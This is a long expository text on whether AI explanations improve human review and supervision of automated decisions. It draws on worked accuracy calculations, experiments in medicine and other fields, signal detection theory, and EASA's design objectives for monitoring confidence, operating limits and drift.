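Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. If the reviewer accepts every answer, accuracy stays at 90 per cent. Now suppose that explanations help the reviewer catch 50 of the 100 errors, but also lead them to reject some right answers. Because each question has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer corrects it, while rejecting a right one creates a new error. The review therefore improves accuracy only if the reviewer rejects fewer than 50 right answers.

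| Reviewer | Errors caught | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90.0% |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 2% of right answers | 50 | 18 | 93.2% |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 5.6% of right answers | 50 | 50 | 90.0% |
| Catches half the errors, rejects 10% of right answers | 50 | 90 | 86.0% |

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer rejects. Then:

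accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review raises accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the chance that the reviewer rejects an error, and *f* is the chance that the reviewer rejects a right answer. The reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject an error as a right answer if the model is right 90 per cent of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99 per cent of the time. An explanation that makes people more suspicious of everything raises both *c* and *f*, so it can easily lower accuracy.

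The condition is less strict when a question has many possible answers, because the reviewer then reworks each rejected case and may arrive at the right answer again. If they get 80 per cent of the reworked cases right, they can reject 200 of the 900 right answers before accuracy falls below 90 per cent, but they will have reworked 250 cases by then. The condition also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly rejected right answer, as may well be true when a doctor looks for tumours, the reviewer in the table could reject up to 500 right answers before review did more harm than good.

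### Justifying an output and checking it

Many explanations give reasons for an output but no way to check it. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is why explanations rarely improve decisions. They judge explanations by *complementary performance*, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In their view, an explanation helps achieve this only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

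Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If a program outputs only that there is a way through, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the program explains its answer by drawing the path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check. The person can quickly accept the correct paths and has to solve only the mazes where the program failed. Together they can therefore do better than either would alone, even if the program is less accurate than the person.

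Whether a reader can check an explanation depends on the task as well as the technique. Suppose a program is asked where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence in a trusted article that gives his birthplace as Ulm. The reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If the same program calls a film review positive and highlights the words "the special effects wowed me", the reader still doesn't know whether the review goes on to call the film terrible.

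Fok and Weld give two reasons why uncheckable explanations fail. A model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which hides the error. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer, which may lead the person to reject the answer. Even a person who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five of these, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and all five achieved complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people also achieved it without explanations, when they saw just the AI's answers and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but five cases are few, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations were checkable. The five also come from mazes, trivia and multiple-choice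 questions, which have definite answers, so it is hard to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the task.

An incomplete explanation can still make an output easier to check, as when a path covers nine-tenths of the maze. A path that runs into a wall shows that the program's explanation is wrong, but not that the maze has no way through. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that the shortest paths to all three would help, but a path to only one would not. An explanation of a choice therefore has to cover the options that the model did not choose.

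The bank's analysts can check only part of what they see. If an alert shows forty payments to new recipients in a day, the analyst can open the account and count them. This confirms the facts behind the score, but not that the customer is laundering money. The check is still useful because the analyst can reject an alert that rests on a data error. A link to the forty payments makes checking easier than a bar showing how much "new recipients" added to the score.

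Some outputs cannot be checked when the decision is due, such as a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. This complicates the idea of *over-reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same favourable recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so accepting the same advice counts as appropriate in one case and as over-reliance in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than the person would alone. Experimenters can count over-reliance because they know the right answers. Before blaming a clerk for approving one bad loan, a manager should find out whether the clerk could have told it from a good one.

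Faithfulness, which testers need, matters less here. If a model guesses an answer and then writes a derivation that the reader can follow and verify, the reader can safely accept the answer, even though the derivation doesn't show how the model reached it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that an explanation can improve a decision even if the person can't fully verify the output, as long as the explanation gives them information about the right answer that they lack. The paper reanalyses two earlier experiments by this standard. In one, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and the explanations gave them little that they couldn't see for themselves. In the other, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions.

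Fok and Weld include deceptive reviews in their list of failures, but the findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Explanations can greatly help people who are bad at a task and still leave them less accurate than the model. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people alone recognised deceptive reviews 51.1 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. With the AI's help they reached 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone reached 87.0 per cent.

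### What experiments have found

The most recent synthesis suggests that explanations help people who find out afterwards whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Both studies compared people working with AI against people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. They measured the difference in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. A positive value means the combination did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance.

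Berger and colleagues estimate an effect size (*g*) of 0.30 when people had explanations and learned the correct answer after each case, and −0.31 when they had explanations without this feedback. The 95 per cent interval for the positive estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. Only ten of the 74 papers included feedback, and none varied it deliberately, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to test whether feedback explains the difference.

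An experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives some reason for caution. They recruited people online, about 100 for each version of the experiment, to judge 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews, or to answer 20 questions from a law school admission test. They chose tasks and examples on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people, to give people and the AI the best chance of complementing each other. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw highlighted words or, for the law questions, a short written argument.

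On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they were right 89 per cent of the time when people saw only the AI's confidence scores, and 88 per cent when the AI also highlighted words supporting its answer. Explanations did not significantly improve on confidence scores in any of the three tasks. As Berger and colleagues would expect, these participants, who had feedback, did better with the AI than either did alone, but they did not need explanations to do it.

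The averages hid a change in behaviour. On the beer reviews and law questions, explanations of the AI's preferred answer led people to reject fewer of its right answers but also fewer of its errors, so their accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes there were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. They also showed people arguments for the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less inclined to agree with an unsure AI, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve, probably because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one.

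Relative skill matters more than explanation in the wider evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023:

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

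Seeing explanations made no significant difference on average. One team in the meta-analysis used the same interface and a 73 per cent accurate AI for several tasks. People identifying birds in photographs scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI. When they judged fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI, which was worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

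The losses in these results are relative to the AI working alone. Where the AI was the stronger partner, people with AI still did much better than people without it (*g* = 0.74). The results therefore don't justify the inference in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. The paper's objection to "human in the loop" as a reassuring label is more convincing. An organisation that uses the phrase should be able to show what the person changes.

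Newer trials also show that doctors often benefit less from a language model than they could. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without one, while the model by itself scored 16 points above the unaided group. The gain was larger in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, where assistance during the consultation raised diagnostic accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. Both trials tested AI assistance as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of explanations.

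Experiments on the explanations themselves have been less encouraging. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested adding a language model's analyses to an AI recommendation. Neither accuracy nor reliance changed significantly, whether people saw the analyses all at once or one after another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual reasoning problems gained mainly from seeing the AI's answer, and no format for presenting additional information was significantly better than another. Accuracy was highest when people saw the probability of each possible answer, but the difference could be due to chance.

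Language models can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so their explanations are a poor guide unless the reader can check them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which people believed plausible long explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Short explanations can also mislead. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites this result in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) as a warning against assuming that explanations improve oversight.

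### Biased models and visible clues

An explanation that doesn't verify an output might still expose a serious flaw in the model's reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each was asked to diagnose two patients unaided and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that had influenced the prediction.

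The explanation often made the model's flaw visible. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that predicted pneumonia from signs of old age. The heatmap highlighted the bones instead of the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
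|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

These changes are relative to an unaided accuracy of 73.0 per cent. With the biased model, heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians well below their unaided accuracy. Jabbour argues that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates about the model. Clinicians can recognise the problem from a heatmap over the ribs only if they know that a sound model would rely on other parts of the image, and take the time to draw that conclusion during a diagnosis. A hospital should therefore not count on its doctors to find a bias that the testers missed.

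### Experts who do benefit

Some specialists do make better decisions with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and recognising harmless lesions, from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. The improvement was statistically significant, but only 34 dermatologists did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same. If an explanation names a feature of the lesion, a dermatologist can look for that feature in the image. Such an explanation would be partly checkable in Fok and Weld's sense, which could explain the gain.

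A study of brain scans found weaker evidence that explanations help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes how 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time unaided, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they covered (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias.

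Positive results also depend on which cases the researchers include. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the experiment included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Explanations that led people to accept all of the AI's advice would produce perfect accuracy in such an experiment. A trial has to include wrong advice to show whether explanations help people distinguish it from correct advice.

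Besides helping people judge the AI, explanations can help them work out the answer themselves. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* studied people without medical training who were interpreting radiology reports. On some tasks that both they and the AI had got wrong, people switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. The explanation apparently drew their attention to evidence that they then interpreted for themselves. A clerk could benefit in the same way from a screen that shows the relevant passages of a file, even if the recommendation beside them is wrong.

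Simkute's doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), finds from literature reviews that many experts consider explanations frustrating and unhelpful, and so don't engage with them. Simkute recommends fitting the explanation to the person's expertise, the risk and the time pressure. A radiologist with a queue of scans may want only a mark on the image, while a trainee may learn from a fuller explanation.

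### How approval becomes routine

An explanation that can be checked does not help a reviewer who has stopped checking. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were really exercising judgement.

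An organisation has to know the model's accuracy on its own cases before it can interpret how often its staff agree with the model. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it in 95 per cent of cases. If the model is right only 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer who agrees with 95 per cent of its outputs has approved at least half of its errors.

A run of good advice can make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the right rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the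 most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so long experience gave only partial protection. The suggestions came from the experimenters rather than a working product, so the figures may not carry over to a clinic.

People also defer more when checking is harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. High volume makes this worse because it leaves less time for each check. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override the result, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade it. A better explanation of the result would have done little to help advisers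 whose managers would not let them change it.

An employer's interests can have the same effect without an explicit ban. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests above fairness.

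People get into the habit of accepting a model's outputs when most of them are right. Bank analysts whose alerts are nearly all false are more likely to get into the habit of closing them, and they then dismiss a genuine case as quickly as the rest.

### Remedies beyond explanation

Many of the steps an organisation can take concern the reviewer's working conditions. It can limit the number of cases per shift so that reviewers have time to check each one properly. It can also change what staff have to write down. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that operators may have to give a reason when they reject an output. If only rejections require a reason, staff can save time by agreeing. Requiring a reason for agreement as well would remove that incentive, provided that staff write it themselves. Analysts who paste the model's explanation into their report can approve an alert without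 forming a view of it.

A supervisor can look for routine approval by rechecking a sample of accepted outputs. In the worked example, 100 approvals by the reviewer who accepts everything would contain about ten errors, and 100 by the reviewer who catches half the errors would contain about five. Chance alone can easily produce that gap. Planting known errors shows the difference more clearly. Of 20 planted errors, the first reviewer would catch none and the second about ten.

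Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they spotted them. Berger and colleagues associate such quick feedback with better use of explanations, but many jobs lack it. For example, an analyst who closes an alert may never find out whether the customer was a criminal.

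A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, especially if neither sees the other's decision. Training that includes examples of the system's failures can also help, as research on process control has found that such examples reduce uncritical acceptance. An organisation can also have people record their own judgement before they see the system's advice. The European Data Protection Supervisor offers most of its measures as proposals, so there is stronger evidence that approval becomes routine than that any particular measure prevents this.

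The most direct way to reduce volume is to ask for fewer approvals. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calculated that automating selected cases would have outperformed the forms of support tested in its visual reasoning experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work between people and AI in advance. On average, the combination outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. If the bank's model closes the clearest alerts, somebody has to monitor those closures, but the analysts can spend the time saved on doubtful alerts, where an explanation they can check is most likely to change the decision.

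## What does a person need when supervising a system that runs by itself?

When a bank lets its model close the clearest alerts, a supervisor has to make sure the closures are sound, but the model closes alerts without the supervisor approving each one first. Baum and Laux describe a safety operator in a similar position, who watches a fleet of warehouse robots through camera feeds and overall figures while the robots navigate and pick items by themselves. An explanation of every turn by every robot would overwhelm this operator.

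A supervisor mainly needs to know what state the system is in, how reliable its current outputs are, whether its inputs are within its operating limits, and what it will do next. Reasons for a single output become useful once something has drawn the supervisor's attention to that output.

People who see only a system's outputs tend to check them one by one. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues describe four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades, or using what they understood of the AI's weaknesses to find wrongly awarded points. These are participants' impressions,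 not counts of errors caught, but both preferred approaches depend on knowing something about the system as a whole.

### From noticing a problem to stopping it

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors the effect. Monitoring includes both noticing a sign of trouble and understanding it, and a person can notice a sign without understanding it.

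Their main example is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, marks suspicious regions and gives a probability. A radiologist deals with individual scans, while a clinical safety officer monitors the tool's performance over time. The table uses their example, but the new scanner is invented.

| Step | What happens in the hospital | Information that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The radiologist sees that the tool missed a bleed, and a dashboard shows the safety officer that misses are rising | Alerts for unusual behaviour, error trends |
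| Understand | The safety officer finds that the extra misses come from a new scanner | Errors by scanner, comparison with the conditions in testing |
| Judge the risk | The radiologist considers the danger to one patient, the safety officer the effect of wrong or missing treatment on many | Estimate of the harm if the error continues |
| Decide | The radiologist overrides the output, and a committee limits the tool to certain patients | Clear rules on when to intervene |
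| Intervene | The radiologist corrects the report, and the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and tells the vendor | A route to the people who can act, and later figures that show whether the change worked |

The safety officer's work is closer to supervision than the radiologist's, because the radiologist has to sign each report before it goes out. A heatmap of one scan may help the radiologist, but it would not show the safety officer that misses are rising or that they come from one machine.

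Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant signs must be available, and the person must be able to detect them and must interpret them correctly. Useful signs include outputs that depart from their expected distribution, violations of the field's rules, valid confidence estimates and disagreement with a reliable outside benchmark. With a language model, they may also include the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before it answers or acts. Monitoring suffers when these signs arrive late or are scattered across several systems. Explanations can help the person interpret a sign by making clear why it matters, for example, "Misses have doubled on scanner B, which was not in the test data."

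Even a supervisor who understands the problem may be unable to stop it. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change what happens, self-control and fitting intentions. Explanations mainly supply the knowledge. In the bank example, closures become final after thirty minutes. If the supervisor needs an hour to reach the manager who can suspend them, the closures already under way will become final first, however well the supervisor understands the fault.

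### How well can a supervisor detect faults?

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as *signal detection*, an approach that Langer, Baum and Schlicker applied to the oversight of AI in 2024. Signal detection theory comes from research on perception. It separates a person's ability to tell faulty outputs from sound ones from their readiness to raise an alarm. It uses three quantities:

- The *hit rate* is the share of faulty outputs for which the person raises an alarm.
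- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs for which the person raises an alarm.
- *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.80) is about 0.84. The theory assumes that every output gives the person some evidence of a fault, and that faulty outputs give more on average. If the evidence follows a normal curve of the same width for both kinds of output, *d′* is the distance between the centers of the two curves. Someone who raises alarms at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their *d′* is zero.

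Suppose 1 per cent of a system's outputs are faulty, and its supervisor has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

*d′* = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.5

Suppose a supervisor checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. The supervisor catches 80 of the faulty outputs but also raises an alarm for 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or about 14 per cent, are real. The supervisor is good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, but sound outputs outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces most of the alarms.

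As with approvals, whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The supervisor intervenes needlessly about six times for every fault caught, so intervening is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than about six times as much harm as a needless intervention.

An explanation can affect these figures in two ways:

| Supervisor | Faults caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | *d′* |
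|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% | 2.5 |
| Same information, but slower to raise an alarm | 56 of 100 | 99 | 36% | 2.5 |
| Better information | 80 of 100 | 99 | 45% | 3.2 |

In the second row, the supervisor has only become more reluctant to raise an alarm. An explanation that makes every output look reasonable can have this effect. The supervisor raises fewer false alarms, which may look like progress, but misses 44 faults instead of 20. In the third row, the supervisor has learned something that helps tell faulty outputs from sound ones, such as which scans came from the new scanner. Only this raises *d′*. Organisations testing an explanation should therefore measure both hits and false alarms, since either figure alone can improve while the supervisor's judgement stays the same.

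Explanations don't change the share of outputs that are faulty. Developers can lower that share by improving the model, and an automatic check can raise it among the cases that reach the supervisor. Suppose a check flags 500 of the 10,000 outputs because their inputs look unusual, and 50 of those 500 are faulty. With the original hit and false-alarm rates, the supervisor catches 40 of the faults and raises about 23 false alarms, so 64 per cent of alarms are real. The other 50 faults are among the 9,500 outputs that nobody reviews, and the organisation needs another way to find them.

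Some faults can't be seen in a single output. A bank's refusal of one applicant may look reasonable even if the bank's model treats a whole group unfairly. The supervisor can detect such a fault only by comparing decisions across many applicants, so the display has to include comparisons between groups.

### Situation awareness and fading attention

A supervisor's hit rate depends partly on *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The warehouse operator might notice that the robots in one aisle have stopped, realise that a fallen box is blocking them, and predict that the loading dock will run out of goods in ten minutes. A display of the robots' planned routes helps with that prediction much more than the reasons for their past choices do.

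EASA asks applicants to design systems that reinforce the situation awareness of the people who work in a team with them. The information should suit the phase of operation and the person's current task, or answer a request. EASA points out that a system can analyse more data than a person can, and that the person does not always need all of it.

Attention also fades, and people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists have studied this effect, the *vigilance decrement*, for about 75 years. Gaube and colleagues conclude that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. If a system produces one output a minute and 1 per cent are faulty, the supervisor waits 100 minutes on average between faults, with little to do and little feedback. If the supervisor's hit rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent over a shift while the false-alarm rate stays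 at 5 per cent, *d′* drops from 2.5 to 1.9 and the number of missed faults doubles.

Automation makes it harder for supervisors to stay alert because it removes the activity that kept them involved. Baum and Laux draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 analysis of the "ironies of automation", which found that the work left to people often becomes more demanding while they get less practice at it. An organisation also can't easily tell whether a supervisor has stopped watching, because an attentive supervisor with nothing to correct leaves the same record as an inattentive one. It could find out by planting faults, like the fictional weapons inserted into airport X-ray images.

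Losing situation awareness is especially dangerous when a person has to take over. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 30 metres a second. If a driver who has stopped following the traffic needs eight seconds to understand it again, the car travels 240 metres before they do. Taking in an explanation of why the system is handing over control uses some of those seconds, so the explanation has to be very short, and the driver needs to have learned the system's limits beforehand.

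*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways automation can protect people. *Soft protection* warns of a hazard and explains it but leaves the decision to the person, who may wrongly override the warning if they have lost track of the situation. The person therefore needs to know why the warning has appeared. *Hard protection* blocks a dangerous action. This can startle an operator who does not know the system well, so operators need to know in advance what it will block.

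More information does not reliably solve these problems. Gaube and colleagues judge that neither explainability nor transparency guarantees that people will understand a system or intervene reliably. EASA recognises that a long explanation takes effort to absorb and may be useless in an emergency, while a very brief one may leave the person without enough understanding to act.

### Confidence and limits in the cockpit

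EASA has turned much of what a supervisor needs into design objectives. In its concept paper on machine learning, it asks the applicant to build a system that can do the following:

- EXP-04: indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurements or a calculation of uncertainty.
- EXP-05: monitor whether its inputs stay within the operating limits, in both their range and their distribution.
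- EXP-06: monitor whether its outputs stay within the specified performance limits.
- EXP-07: monitor whether its confidence stays at the level specified for operation.

In the camera system that finds the runway, for example, these checks catch different problems. If fog makes an image darker than any in the tests, the input is out of range (EXP-05). If the system's estimate of the runway's position jumps 300 metres in a second, the output may break a performance limit (EXP-06). If the image and the position both look normal but the system can barely distinguish the runway from a parallel road, its confidence should fall (EXP-07).

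Range and distribution also need different checks. A single image can be out of range, for example because of fog, but finding out that the aircraft now lands at dusk three times as often as in the test data requires a comparison over many flights.

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Outputs given 95 per cent confidence should be correct about 95 times in 100. If a system is equally confident about its right and wrong answers, its confidence figures don't help the supervisor tell them apart and, in signal detection terms, add nothing to *d′*. The figure should therefore come with evidence of how well it has matched results in similar conditions.

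Two further objectives help users act on the monitoring. EXP-18 requires training and instructions on how to handle the results of the confidence and limit checks. EXP-19 requires that users receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct the problem. A pilot who sees "input outside limits" needs to know whether to land by hand, abort the landing or wait for the next image. Without such a procedure, the warning adds to the pilot's work when there is little time to decide.

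EASA says that people who trust a system may accept less detailed explanations. That is reasonable for routine information, but a supervisor who trusts the system is also less likely to look for problems, and so especially needs clear warnings about its limits. EASA notes that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase trust, but it is good for a supervisor to lose trust when the loss is justified.

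Like the objectives for testers, these objectives specify what a system should provide but do not include a test of whether it helps. An applicant could meet them with a display that pilots overlook.

### What changes as the system gains authority

In the same paper, EASA relates the operator's need for explanation to the system's level of authority:

| Level | EASA's example | Expected change in how people and AI interact | What the operator needs explained |
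|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Improved display of nearby aircraft | None | Nothing beyond what existing systems provide |
| 1B: assistance | Suggested diversion route | Medium | Enough to use the advice in their own decision |
| 2A: cooperation | Automatic configuration of the aircraft for landing | Medium | Enough to work with the system on tasks divided in advance |
| 2B: collaboration | Virtual co-pilot | High | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a common goal |
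| 3A: advanced automation with a person in reserve | One person on the ground managing several drones | Very high | Enough to override a decision when necessary |
| 3B: full autonomy | Flight without a human operator | Not applicable | Nothing, because there is no operator |

The grades from "medium" to "very high" measure how much the interaction changes. EASA describes the need for explanation only in words, but its descriptions follow the same pattern. The operator's need grows as authority passes to the system, then disappears when there is no operator left. Engineers, certifiers and investigators still need explanations at the highest level, and EASA expects its guidance on explanations for them to apply to Levels 1 to 3.

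The table is least specific at Level 3A, where the supervisor's task is hardest. The entry there is an "appropriate level of explanation or information", with no detail about what that includes. Suppose one person manages six drones and each raises two alarms an hour. That leaves five minutes per alarm if the alarms are evenly spaced, and much less if bad weather affects all six at once. This person first needs to know which drone to deal with and how long the others can safely wait.

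In a paper prepared for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes a Level 0 in the scheme, for systems that gather and analyse information but have no direct contact with an end user and no link to decisions. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. In June 2026, EASA released for comment a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3.

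### Reviewing logs and watching for drift

Some faults develop too slowly for anyone watching a live display to notice. *Drift* is a change over time that makes a model less reliable, such as a shift in its inputs away from the data used to test it. Suppose the bank's model normally closes 20 per cent of its 200 daily alerts. A jump to 50 per cent would be obvious within a morning, but a single day at 23 per cent would mean little, because chance alone typically moves the daily figure by about 2.8 percentage points. Over eight days and 1,600 alerts, chance typically moves the average by only one point, so an average of 23 per cent over that period would be a strong sign that something has changed.

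The supervisor of the live system needs an alarm for sudden jumps, and whoever reviews the logs needs averages over longer periods, with the normal range of variation marked. Both also need to know what else changed at the time, such as a new payment form or a model update.

Input checks can't detect every kind of drift. If money launderers learn to imitate ordinary customers, the payments may look just like those in the test data while the model misses more crime. To detect this, the bank has to investigate a sample of closed alerts and compare the results with the model's scores.

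EASA divides this work between two organisations. The organisation that uses the system monitors whether its operations are safe, and the applicant seeking approval for the system watches for departures from expected behaviour, including drift. The recorded data should show what kind of deviation occurred, when it occurred and how severe it was. Reviewers should be able to use the data to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around the deviation and to identify trends. They also need tools that make the records readable.

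University tutors reviewed students' chats with an AI learning assistant for three months and told Faas and colleagues that the work was manageable but repetitive. They were unsure what the assistant was meant to do, and one noticed having treated the same thing as a problem in one chat but not in another. Without an agreed standard, no one can tell a real problem from a false alarm, and more information about the assistant would not have changed that.

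In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it gave shorter explanations of context and hints that revealed less of the answer. Afterwards, all but one of the tutors rated their sense of mastery higher. Because the changes were all made at the same time and there were only eight tutors, the study can't show which change helped.

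The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for a missing link between a reviewer's feedback and the system's behaviour. Once that link exists, reviewers need to see which of their comments led to a change, what changed, and whether later conversations improved.

The tutors liked the filter because it let them choose the conversations that interested them most. That may help them stay attentive, but interesting conversations are not necessarily the faulty ones. A tutor who filters for long chats may never see the short ones in which the assistant gives away the answer. A sensible compromise is to assign part of the sample at random and let reviewers choose the rest.

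Random sampling also takes time. Eight tutors who each read five conversations a week cover 40. If 1 per cent of conversations contain a certain fault, a random sample of 40 has about a one-in-three chance of including it. After twelve weeks and 480 conversations, the chance is about 99 per cent. Tutors reviewing logs can therefore find a rare fault that persists, but often only weeks after the first students have encountered it.

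### When the approver is also the overseer

Organisations often ask the people who approve outputs to monitor the system as well. A bank analyst might decide on individual alerts and also report when the model seems to be getting worse. Baum and Laux see a conflict between these roles. Approving outputs helps the analyst get to know the model, but it also makes them part of the process they are meant to judge from outside.

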